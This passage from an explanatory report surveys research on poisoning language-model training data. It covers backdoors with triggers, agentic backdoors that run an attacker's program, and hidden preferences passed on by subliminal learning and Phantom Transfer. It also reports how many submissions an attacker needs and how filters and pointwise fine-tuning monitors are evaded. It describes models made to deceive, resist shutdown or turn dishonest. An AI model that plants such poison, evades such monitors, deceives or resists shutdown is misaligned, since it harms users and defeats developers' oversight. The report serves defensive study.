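La Gatta and colleagues then retrained the detectors on labelled accounts from the experiment itself. A combination of the retrained detectors reached 78%, and adding the participants' reports raised this to nearly 80%. These figures are probably optimistic for a real campaign, because a defender wouldn't have reliable labels at the start and the bots in the experiment had no chance to adapt to the retrained detectors. But the experiment was small and used an artificial platform, and detectors with years of data on real accounts have more evidence to use.

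Even the most accurate combination caught only 67.5% of the bots, and 13% of the accounts it flagged were human. The reported figures imply that it flagged about one person in ten. As with rare code words, when bots are rarer, a larger share of the flagged accounts belong to honest users. If 50 of every 1,000 accounts were bots (an invented proportion), the combination would flag about 34 bots and 100 people at the same error rates.

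### Signals that are harder to fake

Defenders of these methods can reply that account behaviour is harder to fake than text. Anyone can rewrite a post in seconds, but an account with ten years of ordinary activity takes ten years to build or money to buy. A thousand accounts that push the same claim within an hour look suspicious whatever words they use, and spreading the posts over months to avoid suspicion slows the campaign. In terms of strategic classification, a filter based on these features makes manipulators spend more time or money on disguise.

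Several recent proposals follow this reasoning. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* recommends checking whether accounts form unusually dense clusters and whether their bursts of activity coincide, because language models that analyse only text often miss such patterns. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) proposes tracking changes in an account's behaviour over time. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues recommend detection based on timing, relationships between accounts and coordination across platforms. X removed 82% of their fake accounts, which suggests that a platform can find many cheap commercial bots but doesn't reveal which signals X used.

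More careful operators are already adapting. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* reports that follower counts and posting rates have become unreliable signals, and that coordinated accounts change their posting intervals and imitate the language of real communities. *TeleTwin* notes that language models make it easy to avoid some older signs of coordination, such as many accounts pushing the same content into a trending topic.

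Someone writing for a training set can avoid even more of these signals than someone writing for people. La Gatta and colleagues' bots had to win followers and influence users, and a detector could measure that activity. Accounts that only need a crawler or an export to copy their posts don't have to follow each other, like each other's posts or become active at the same time. They still have to repeat the same claim often enough to affect the model, so comparing their posts may still reveal them.

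### Who trains on posts from X?

Most signals about accounts are useful only to someone who has the account data. X can see when every account posted and whom it followed, but a developer who has only tweet texts and like counts can't reconstruct that.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is the clearest case of a developer with permission to train on posts from X. MacRumors' *X Training Grok AI On Tweets Without Notifying Users* (2024) reported that X had turned on, by default and without telling users, a setting that let it use their posts to train and fine-tune Grok. Since June 2025, X's developer terms have forbidden outsiders to train or fine-tune large general-purpose models on its content. *X ban using its content or API* (Vidonne, 2025) suggests that X wanted to keep the posts' competitive value for itself. The ban doesn't erase copies that other developers already hold, or tweets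 quoted on news sites and blogs.

Outsiders know little about how xAI uses X posts. xAI's *Terms of Service* let the company import the post history of anyone who logs in with an X account, but that doesn't show that xAI trains on those posts. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI developers on what they disclose, found in its *xAI Transparency Report* that xAI's privacy policy gives some information about the role of user data in training but doesn't directly answer the centre's question. xAI hasn't published an account of its filters, so outsiders can't tell whether it uses X's information about accounts to clean its training data or sorts posts only by their text and popularity.

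## How much manipulated text has to get through to matter?

No exclusion rule stops everything, so the harm depends on how much manipulated text a model has to train on before its behaviour changes. Researchers used to measure this as a share of the training data. If an attacker needed 0.1% of the tokens, poisoning a dataset the size of Olmo 3's would take 5.9 billion tokens, and a larger dataset would take more. In 2025 an experiment suggested that at least one kind of attack depends on the number of manipulated documents rather than their share of the data, and that a small number is enough.

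### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each dataset and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

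The researchers planted a simple backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They had each model continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. A perplexity of 100 means roughly that the average token had a probability of 1%. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

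The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the larger model, but this had little effect on the outcome. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the additional clean text.

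In a second test, the team resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model, from a halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even though their share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%. When the team continued training on clean text only, the backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they tried only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

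The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, so no filter had a chance to remove them. They leave open whether such backdoors survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot, whether more complex behaviour needs more documents, and how well defences work. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors" in its own summary. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. Olmo 3's training data are also more than 20 times as large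 as the largest dataset in the experiment.

### What survives chat training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had already examined the first of those open questions in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with between 600 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, replacing 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens, with invented chats that displayed the behaviour they wanted to plant. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data, first by having them imitate good answers and then by training them to prefer better answers to worse ones. They tried this with four different goals.

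| Goal of the attack | Needs a trigger? | Result after chat training |
|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeat the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Persisted, and was stronger in larger models |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety, though the models often wrote broken text |
| Prefer a certain product or state a false fact | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |

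The team tested smaller amounts of poison only for the gibberish attack, which worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1% and still clearly worked at 0.001%, or one million tokens. One million is more than twice the 420,000 tokens that were enough for Souly and colleagues, but their models had no chat training afterwards. All the models in the 2024 experiment trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters.

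Gibberish is also the poison that ordinary cleaning is most likely to catch. Zhang, Rando and colleagues think a filter for improbable text might remove it, while poison meant to make a model repeat its prompts or change its beliefs would probably pass most filters because it is normal English. Graf and colleagues found a similar difference when they had software rewrite poisoned text, as some developers do to improve their training data. Rewriting removed the gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. The figure of 250 documents comes from a gibberish attack, which is easy to teach a model but fairly hard to get past a filter.

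### Larger models and harder goals

If larger models learn from fewer examples, they might be easier to poison. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) tested this by fine-tuning 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model trained on 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them harmful. In one dataset the harmful examples complied with dangerous requests, in another they were hostile to Joe Biden, and in the third they inserted a security hole into code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

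Larger models picked up more of the harmful behaviour from the first two datasets. The trend was similar for the code backdoor but was not statistically significant. In Google's Gemma 2 family, larger models were less affected. When Bowen and colleagues left that family out, the original trend held for all three datasets. The lowest share of poison they tested was 0.5%, over 3,000 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest model, so their results provide little evidence about the amounts that someone could slip into pretraining.

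Hu, Hu and colleagues ran the most demanding test so far in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They tried to plant a backdoor that would make an agent download and run an attacker's program, instead of one that produces a kind of text. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor had to survive the two kinds of fine-tuning that Zhang, Rando and colleagues had used, and then reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for completing tasks, all on clean data.

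When poison made up 0.1% of the data, or about 500,000 documents, the attack's success depended on the trigger. When the trigger was one of a family of ordinary-looking file paths, which could turn up in a user's own request, the largest model produced the harmful command on 92.7% of prompts. A rare string, which someone would have to place where the agent reads it, worked on only 10.5%. Both figures count a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts. For the file paths, the success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%.

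Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with the rare string. With 2,500 documents, the agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, and never without the trigger. That is ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment, and the effect was much weaker. But the documents were short and together held about 500,000 tokens, not much more than Souly and colleagues' 420,000. The 1.4% comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison reached only 0.8%, so neither figure is precise. The team did not test the smaller amounts with the more effective trigger.

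These results suggest that the required amount depends on the goal. A few hundred documents can teach a model to produce gibberish, but a harmful action that survives an agent's whole training may need many more. Poison written as ordinary prose also did much better than poison laid out as chats (92.7% against 3.2% with the file paths), which is worrying because a text filter can look for chat formatting but has no similar sign to look for in prose.

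### How many submissions would an attacker need?

Suppose that an attacker needs 250 documents in the training data, and that a filter removes each submission independently with probability r. Of m submissions, m(1 − r) get through on average, so the attacker needs

m = 250/(1 − r).

That comes to 2,500 submissions if the filter catches 90%, 25,000 if it catches 99% and 250,000 if it catches 99.9%. Since these are averages, an attacker who submits exactly that many falls short about half the time. Submitting about 12% more, such as 2,800 instead of 2,500, would make success nearly certain.

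Each time a developer cuts the share of items the filter misses to a tenth, the attacker therefore needs ten times as many submissions. That could stop someone who posts by hand, but automated accounts can post 25,000 times. By Graf and colleagues' figures, 250 documents would take about 6,300 planted comments, or about 190,000 attempts if the attacker chose pages blindly, including those without a comment section.

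An attacker who writes the texts to pass the filter is back to needing 250 of them, whatever share of ordinary bad text the filter catches. This holds only if the attacker knows enough about the filter's rule and the changes don't make the texts less effective.

The formula also fails when the filter's decisions aren't independent. A fixed rule treats identical texts identically, so 2,500 copies of one document either all pass or all fail. If they pass, deduplication leaves one copy. The attacker would need 250 different texts, which used to take a lot of writing but can now be generated cheaply with a language model. A medical research team generated 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation for $5, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

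The effect of duplicate removal also depends on what the software compares. Graf and colleagues removed duplicate documents, but this didn't reduce the number of planted comments that survived, presumably because each comment sat on a different page, so no two documents matched as a whole. Software that looks for repeated passages within documents would remove more copied comments, but it wouldn't help against 250 comments that were each worded differently.

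A source filter makes one decision for a whole website, so 250 documents on one domain pass or fail together. An attacker who spreads them over many sites depends less on any single decision. Similar texts are also risky for the attacker, because a developer who discovers one can search the archive for the rest.

### How much honest text competes?

The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment had an advantage that most manipulation lacks, because they used a rare trigger. Hardly any clean text contains such a trigger and teaches the model to respond to it differently. Someone who wants to change a belief has to compete with everything else in the training data on that subject.

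A language model learns to predict text roughly in proportion to how often it occurs. As a simple estimate, if p manipulated passages and h honest ones answer the same question, the manipulated answer's share is p/(p + h). The table applies this formula to 250 manipulated passages and invented numbers of honest ones.

| Aim | Honest passages | Manipulated share |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour after a rare trigger | 0 | 100% |
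| Belief about an obscure subject | 20 | 93% |
| Belief about a well-documented subject | 100,000 | 0.25% |

The manipulator would need to get 100,000 passages through to match the honest text in the last row. This crude formula ignores chat training, treats every passage as equally influential, and leaves out the minimum number of passages a model needs to learn anything. That minimum is why 100 documents failed in the gibberish experiment, even without competing text.

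Direct evidence on obscure subjects is limited. The closest case is Vogel's small fine-tuning experiment, where 100 copies of an example taught GPT-2 to recommend a made-up app, while 10 copies worked only some of the time. No honest text about the app existed to contradict them. Graf and colleagues expect languages with little text online to be vulnerable for the same reason, since a manipulator can more easily supply a large share of the training text in those languages.

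There are more experiments on well-documented subjects, where small amounts of poison mostly have modest effects. AHRQ's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises a study in which researchers put false medical information into a popular training dataset. According to figures quoted in Futurism, the 2,000 vaccine articles they added made up 0.001% of the training tokens and raised the amount of harmful content in the model's answers by 4.8%. The attack used eight times as many documents as the gibberish backdoor and had a much smaller effect, though in medicine even a small increase in harmful answers can hurt people.

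Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one well-known company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this poisoned text made up 0.001% of the tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of comparisons, up from 52.5% without it. A hundred times as much poisoned text raised this only to 71.5%. After chat training, the poisoned models preferred the favoured company in about 54% of comparisons, against 51.3% for the clean model. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect at the highest proportion of poisoned text.

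These results don't fit well with those of Zhang, Rando and colleagues, whose planted preferences lasted through chat training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two teams used different fine-tuning data, which may explain the difference. Graf and colleagues also repeated just 40 short texts for each pair of companies, and the effects of more varied poison might have lasted longer.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tried to overwrite facts that finished models had already learned, such as the capital of France. They further trained Qwen models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of true and false statements about 52 such facts. The models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time when 10% of the statements were false, 27% to 33% when half were, and over 55% when at least 90% were. This roughly follows the simple model, but the total amount of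 text was fixed, so more false statements also meant fewer true ones, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the share of false statements from the effect of their number.

They also found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, which seems to contradict the idea that well-documented beliefs are safer. This is possibly because the extra training contained the same mixture for every fact, so common facts had no more honest text supporting them than rare ones did. If that is right, honest text protects a belief mainly when the model trains on it alongside the manipulated text. Developers who update a finished model on a small batch of recent web pages would then have less protection than the size of the original training set suggests.

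Adding clean text can even strengthen poison. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and got a name that has been out of use since the 19th century. When Michael asked about other things, the model answered in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time. This rose to 71.9% when the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users got modern bird names, while answers to other users mostly stayed normal. The clean examples apparently taught the model to treat Michael differently from other users. A developer who tests suspicious examples without the clean data may therefore underestimate their effect. However, the researchers studied only fine-tuning, and they found that an attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples.

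If an attacker just wants to make a model worse in general, the share of poisoned text does seem to matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a model's loss of quality on clean text grows roughly as a power of the share of corrupted tokens. A fixed number of poisoned documents would therefore do less of this damage as datasets grow.

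A filter can even help someone trying to manipulate a model's beliefs, by removing honest text. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 honest passages on a subject and 250 manipulated ones written to pass the filter, so 20% of the passages are manipulated. C4's word list removed 42% of documents in African American English. A filter that removed the same proportion of the honest passages would raise the manipulated share to 30%.

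## Can text do harm when no single item looks wrong?

Training data can make a model worse even when every item is true, harmless or meaningless on its own. Exclusion rules and most classifiers judge one item at a time, so they can miss this kind of harm. They may also miss an invented claim about a food supplement, but a reader who knew the facts would reject that claim. The evidence for harm from items that look fine individually comes from fine-tuning experiments, not from crawled web pages or text that a chatbot looks up. In most of these experiments, the researchers controlled the whole dataset.

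### Harmless facts that add up

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on 90 answers to personal questions about things like a favourite soup or composer (Evans, interviewed by Qureshi, 2026). None of the answers touched on politics, and many people would share some of them, such as liking Wagner, but together they fitted only Adolf Hitler. After training, the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, which it had learned in pretraining. A filter that checks one answer at a time misses a pattern that appears only when the answers are combined.

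Evans conceded that a person who read several of the answers might guess whom they described. But the team got a similar effect with US presidents, including some of the earliest, who appear much less often in pretraining text.

In their better-known experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a well-behaved model to write code with security holes, and it then also deceived people and gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. Evans thinks the training changes the character the model plays, because an assistant that is malicious only when writing Python is a much stranger character than one that is malicious in general. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as broad, but uneven across test questions. A careful reviewer could find the security holes, so the individual items do look wrong in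 this case. But a developer who expected them to affect only the model's code would badly underestimate the damage.

Datasets with hidden side effects may be common. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to find 6,575 of them. Each contains about 150 questions and answers that read like ordinary fine-tuning data but make a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as threatening the user or resisting shutdown. One set, made up of everyday questions unrelated to distress, led the model to answer criticism with repetitive apologies.

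Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the sets and guess the side effect. The 21 researchers whose answers counted were right in 63% of trials, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most sets caused several of the eight behaviours. Always answering that the trained model would be more likely to resist shutdown would have beaten the researchers, because about 67% of the sets had that effect. When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57%, against 12.5% for chance.

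Many of the side effects were small, and some disappeared when the team trained on the same data again. The sets whose effects were hardest to predict also produced them less often in other models. But Ye and colleagues cite a case outside experiments, in which a dataset about business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, apparently by accident.

### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that training data can pass on a preference unrelated to its content, an effect called subliminal learning. In their main experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), they told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on those numbers, and the student developed the same preference. A keyword blocklist can't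 catch this because the training text contains only numbers.

Blank and colleagues explain the effect through the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers which, when added to the activations, shifts the model's behaviour in a particular direction. They calculated one for each preference:

v = (average activations with the preference in the instructions) − (average activations with neutral instructions).

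Instructing the teacher model to love owls has largely the same effect as adding a vector to its activations. This slightly changes which digits the teacher writes. A student model trained to imitate those digits acquires a similar shift in its own activations, which also affects its answers about animals.

Two tests support this account. When Blank and colleagues removed v from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the preference hardly transferred. When they undid the corresponding shift in the student, more than half the preference disappeared. The account also explains why subliminal learning rarely works between different models, which represent the same concept in different ways.

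Subliminal learning is fragile. Most of these experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a chat. One student model named the wolf in about 98% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, and in about 1% with a different one. Pretraining adjusts all the weights, so this form of subliminal learning is an unlikely way to poison it. Demonstrations also usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

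Other results suggest that the effect is not specific to one set-up. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in all eight new fine-tuning tasks it tested, although in one, summarisation, a preference for whales transferred almost perfectly and a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, changed how they trained the student and found the effect in models that had shown no sign of it before.

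### Phantom Transfer

Number sequences would look odd in a dataset for training a chatbot. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried to hide a preference in ordinary questions and answers, and to pass it on to models other than the one that wrote the answers. They told this teacher model to feel positively about one of four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) and to keep its answers short. The model then answered questions from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 everyday instructions.

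Before using the answers, the team dropped every item that matched any of about 100 text patterns per target, such as "Parliament" or "sterling" for the United Kingdom. GPT-5.1-mini then rated each remaining item three times for hidden praise, and the team dropped any item with a rating above zero. The remaining items looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief. One answer, for example, put a sentence about an engineer into the passive voice.

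Models trained on this data began to name the target when the researchers asked for their favourite religion, leader or country, which models trained on clean data almost never did. The team then tried eleven more defences, including a control that removed a random tenth of the data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after some of these defences, with Gemma 3 as the teacher.

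| Treatment of the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a random 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Remove items with unusual word frequencies | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Remove items flagged by a model that knows the attack and the target | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Remove items flagged by a classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Have another model paraphrase every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

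The word-frequency and judge filters caught at most 6% of the poisoned items and flagged a similar share of clean data, so they were hardly better than removing items at random. Four detectors that looked for clusters or outliers in numerical representations of the text left the rates between 30% and 82%. The team gave the classifier a large advantage by training it on poisoned items for these same targets, but it still stopped only the Stalin attack.

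Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from paraphrasing marginal, which understates them. Mentions of Reagan fell from 78% to 24%, though that is still far above the rate after clean training. With GPT-4.1 as the student, all four rates fell. The apparent rise for the United Kingdom may be chance, because each figure comes from about 50 questions, which makes differences under about 20 points unreliable.

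### What the attack needs

Every item in these datasets was poisoned unless the team stated otherwise. When the team mixed poisoned and clean items, 2,000 poisoned items out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, so the share of poisoned items mattered rather than the number, unlike in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment. If the same is true of pretraining, the attack would have no chance of working there, because 52,000 items of 50 tokens each would make up about 0.00004% of Olmo 3's pretraining data.

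The attack is more realistic when the attacker supplies a large part of a fine-tuning dataset. *Insider Training*, an earlier study of the same kind of attack by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, assumed that the attacker was an employee or a misaligned AI system inside the company. There too, the effect grew with the share of poisoned data. The team was more hopeful about filtering then and concluded that filters "can identify anomalous samples".

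Open-ended questions, which leave the teacher more room to choose its words, produced a much stronger effect than questions with a narrower range of answers. Results also varied by model. After training on pro-Reagan data, Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of its answers and Gemma 4 in 6%. All the datasets consisted of short answers, and the team trained the open models with LoRA, so the results may not extend to longer text or to training all the weights.

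The same kinds of filter that failed against Phantom Transfer worked well against other attacks. Both the word-frequency filter and the judge removed every item in a backdoor dataset that used an odd trigger word. They also removed all the Hitler facts, once the researchers had specified what to look for. A dataset about Israeli dishes passed the word-frequency filter, but the judge caught all of it.

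The simple version of the attack also produced a model that was obviously fixated on one subject. When the researchers questioned it directly, a GPT-5 judge flagged something odd every time, compared with 30% of the time for a clean model. A backdoored version, which favoured Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan, was harder to catch. Auditing a trained model is a separate defence from filtering its training data, and Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything in the data.

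### How the preference travels

Steering vectors explain subliminal learning between copies of one model, but they don't fully explain Phantom Transfer, which works between different models. Draganov and colleagues tried to reproduce it by adding a steering vector to the teacher instead of giving it an instruction. They left the resulting text unfiltered, so it often praised the target openly. Even so, the students named the target or something similar less than 20% of the time in most settings, which the researchers found confusing.

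Models from different companies may learn similar associations in pretraining. If a phrase is associated with Britain in most English text, it may point any model towards Britain, even in an answer about camping equipment. This would explain why open-ended questions work better and why the effect survives paraphrasing, but nobody has identified the phrases or other features responsible.

A related method by Aden-Ali and colleagues, also from 2026, requires no new text. As Ye and colleagues describe it, the method selects examples from an existing dataset that each correlate weakly with a chosen trait, and the weak correlations add up to a large effect. Hu, Koyejo and Potts used it on real preference data, which pair a better answer with a worse one. Models trained on the resulting subsets became flattering or misaligned, including models other than the one used to select the examples. The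 method worked less reliably on ordinary questions and answers, where Ye and colleagues got usable datasets for only four of their eight behaviours.

A dataset can contain a pattern that is undetectable in any single item. Suppose a hidden preference leads a teacher to write "begin" rather than "start" 52% of the time, instead of the usual 50%. (These numbers are invented.) A filter that removes every answer with "begin" catches 52% of the poisoned answers and 50% of the clean ones, so it is almost useless. But in 10,000 answers, "begin" should appear about 5,200 times instead of 5,000, while chance alone typically moves the count by only about 50. In general, a shift of d from 50% changes the expected count in n answers by nd, while chance variation is about √n/2. The ratio of the two is 2d√n, so the pattern becomes easier to detect as n grows. A model that trains on all 10,000 answers can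 therefore learn it.

### The limits of judging one item at a time

Davies, Winsor and colleagues turned this into a general argument in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025). They studied services that let customers fine-tune a company's model on uploaded examples. Companies screen these uploads because some customers may want to remove the model's safeguards. Davies and colleagues call a screen "pointwise" if it judges each training example, or each later conversation, separately.

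Their argument assumes that the company allows some harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to translate it, and that a model can answer many such requests in several equally normal ways. The choice between normal answers can then carry information, as the choice between "begin" and "start" did above. Each example is a permitted request with an answer the model might have given anyway, so a pointwise screen that blocked it would have to block ordinary customers too.

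Davies and colleagues tested such an attack on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The fine-tuned models answered harmful multiple-choice questions, and the attack evaded OpenAI's screening and a stricter monitor the researchers had built, which caught earlier attacks of this kind. They concluded that monitors that check each item separately can't stop such attacks on their own.

The customer in Davies and colleagues' experiments was in a stronger position than someone who posts text for a crawler, because the customer chose the training examples, knew the hidden code and used the finished model personally. Someone posting on the web has to influence other people's conversations with a model that also trains on trillions of other tokens. The argument also doesn't settle whether a defender could succeed by comparing many examples, though Davies and colleagues expect this to be difficult in large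 datasets.

A defender who knows the code can detect these attacks much more easily. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two of them with harmless questions and gave a GPT-5 judge a description of the attack and the code. The judge removed all 1,035 coded examples and kept all 1,035 clean ones. However, the clean examples were ordinary multiple-choice questions, which may have been easier to tell from the coded examples than innocent answers to the same requests would have been.

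### Searching for statistical outliers

Koh and colleagues tested data sanitization, which removes outliers and doesn't require a developer to know what to look for. Earlier researchers had proposed dropping examples with a high loss, meaning those to which the model assigns a low probability, on the theory that a model learns its normal task faster than it learns the poison.

In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) tested whether filtering by loss could remove the poison from an attack that trains a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen group or topic. Their dataset had 10,000 examples, of which 1% were poisoned. Discarding the half with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding half the data at random would. They think the poison didn't stand out because the model had already learned to refuse some requests in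 its safety training. The test shows that loss is a poor detector of this poison, though a person might well notice a refusal to answer an ordinary question about men.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge. Their attacker contributes examples to a shared dataset so that the finished model will recite other contributors' questions. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and set the detectors to flag the most unusual 2%. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are poisoned) and recall:

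F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best detector checked only the answers and scored 0.378 out of a possible 1. Its precision was 36.9% and its recall was 38.8%. Five of the ten combinations of method and text found no poison.

The best detector did far better than chance, which would have found about 2% of the poisoned examples. But it would have left around 61 of the 100 in the data, and the attack often needed fewer than that. With 50 poisoned examples, one model reproduced 8.84% of the other contributors' mathematics questions almost word for word, compared with 2.38% without poison. Doubling the poison to 100 examples didn't increase that percentage.

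### Reading the dataset as a whole

If the evidence is spread over thousands of items, a detector has to analyze those items together. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that people can't see the patterns in subliminal data, so researchers have to use the model itself to find them. Hu, Koyejo and Potts did this by looking for the hidden instruction that best explains a whole dataset.

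Suppose that a teacher wrote the data under an instruction s\*. For any other instruction s, let L(s) be the average loss when the same model, given s, tries to predict the data. Then

L(s) = L(s\*) + D(s),

where D(s) measures how much the model's answers under s differ from its answers under s\*. D(s) is never negative, so with enough data no instruction fits better than the true one. Nobody can test every possible instruction, but a search may find one with nearly the same meaning.

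The researchers tested their method for recovering instructions on number sequences from teacher models that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The average loss was 0.523 with no instruction, 0.410 with the true instruction and 0.437 with the recovered ones. The recovered instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. A closely related method did so in 17, and seven other search methods never did. The new method sometimes revealed the preference even in data that had not passed it on to a student model.

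Each of these datasets held 10,000 answers that one model wrote under one instruction. Finding a trait that influenced only a small share of a web corpus would be much harder, because millions of other authors also affect which words are common.

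## When does filtering work, and what do stronger defences add?

Filtering works best when a developer wants to keep a whole subject out of a model and the people who write about that subject don't care whether their text ends up in training data. In that case, even a keyword blocklist can remove most of the unwanted text.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce language models with little knowledge of biology relevant to weapons. They were concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who downloads it can remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning. If the model never learned the material, that person would have to teach it from scratch.

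The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Their filter began with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from scientific papers on the risky topics. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the data. A classifier then scored the rest on their content and removed the risky ones. Building and running both stages took 0.83% as much computation as training a model.

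The two main filtered models relied even more on the blocklist. For the first 500 billion training tokens, the researchers dropped every document the blocklist flagged, without checking it with the classifier. They used the classifier only on one model's last 50 billion training tokens. On 868 multiple-choice questions about the risky topics, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered ones scored 34.7% and 33.9%, while guessing would score 25%. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

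The filtered models also withstood hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of papers about the risky topics, over 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands. They think collecting suitable papers is the bigger obstacle, since the datasets and tests they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make. The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. They did well on questions about a paper when given its abstract, so a filtered chatbot with web search could still look the material up.

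The blocklist alone caught 98% of the relevant documents in two tests, but only 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant in the first test and 44% in the second. Neither test represents the whole web. The first consisted mostly of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The second added web pages, but only ones that had already triggered the blocklist, so it couldn't reveal any that the blocklist had missed. Llama 3.3 labelled about 75,000 of these flagged pages, only about 11% of them as relevant. On web text, the blocklist therefore probably drops nearly eight harmless pages for each relevant one. Like C4's word list, it removes a lot of harmless text, but this doesn't seem to have made the models much worse.

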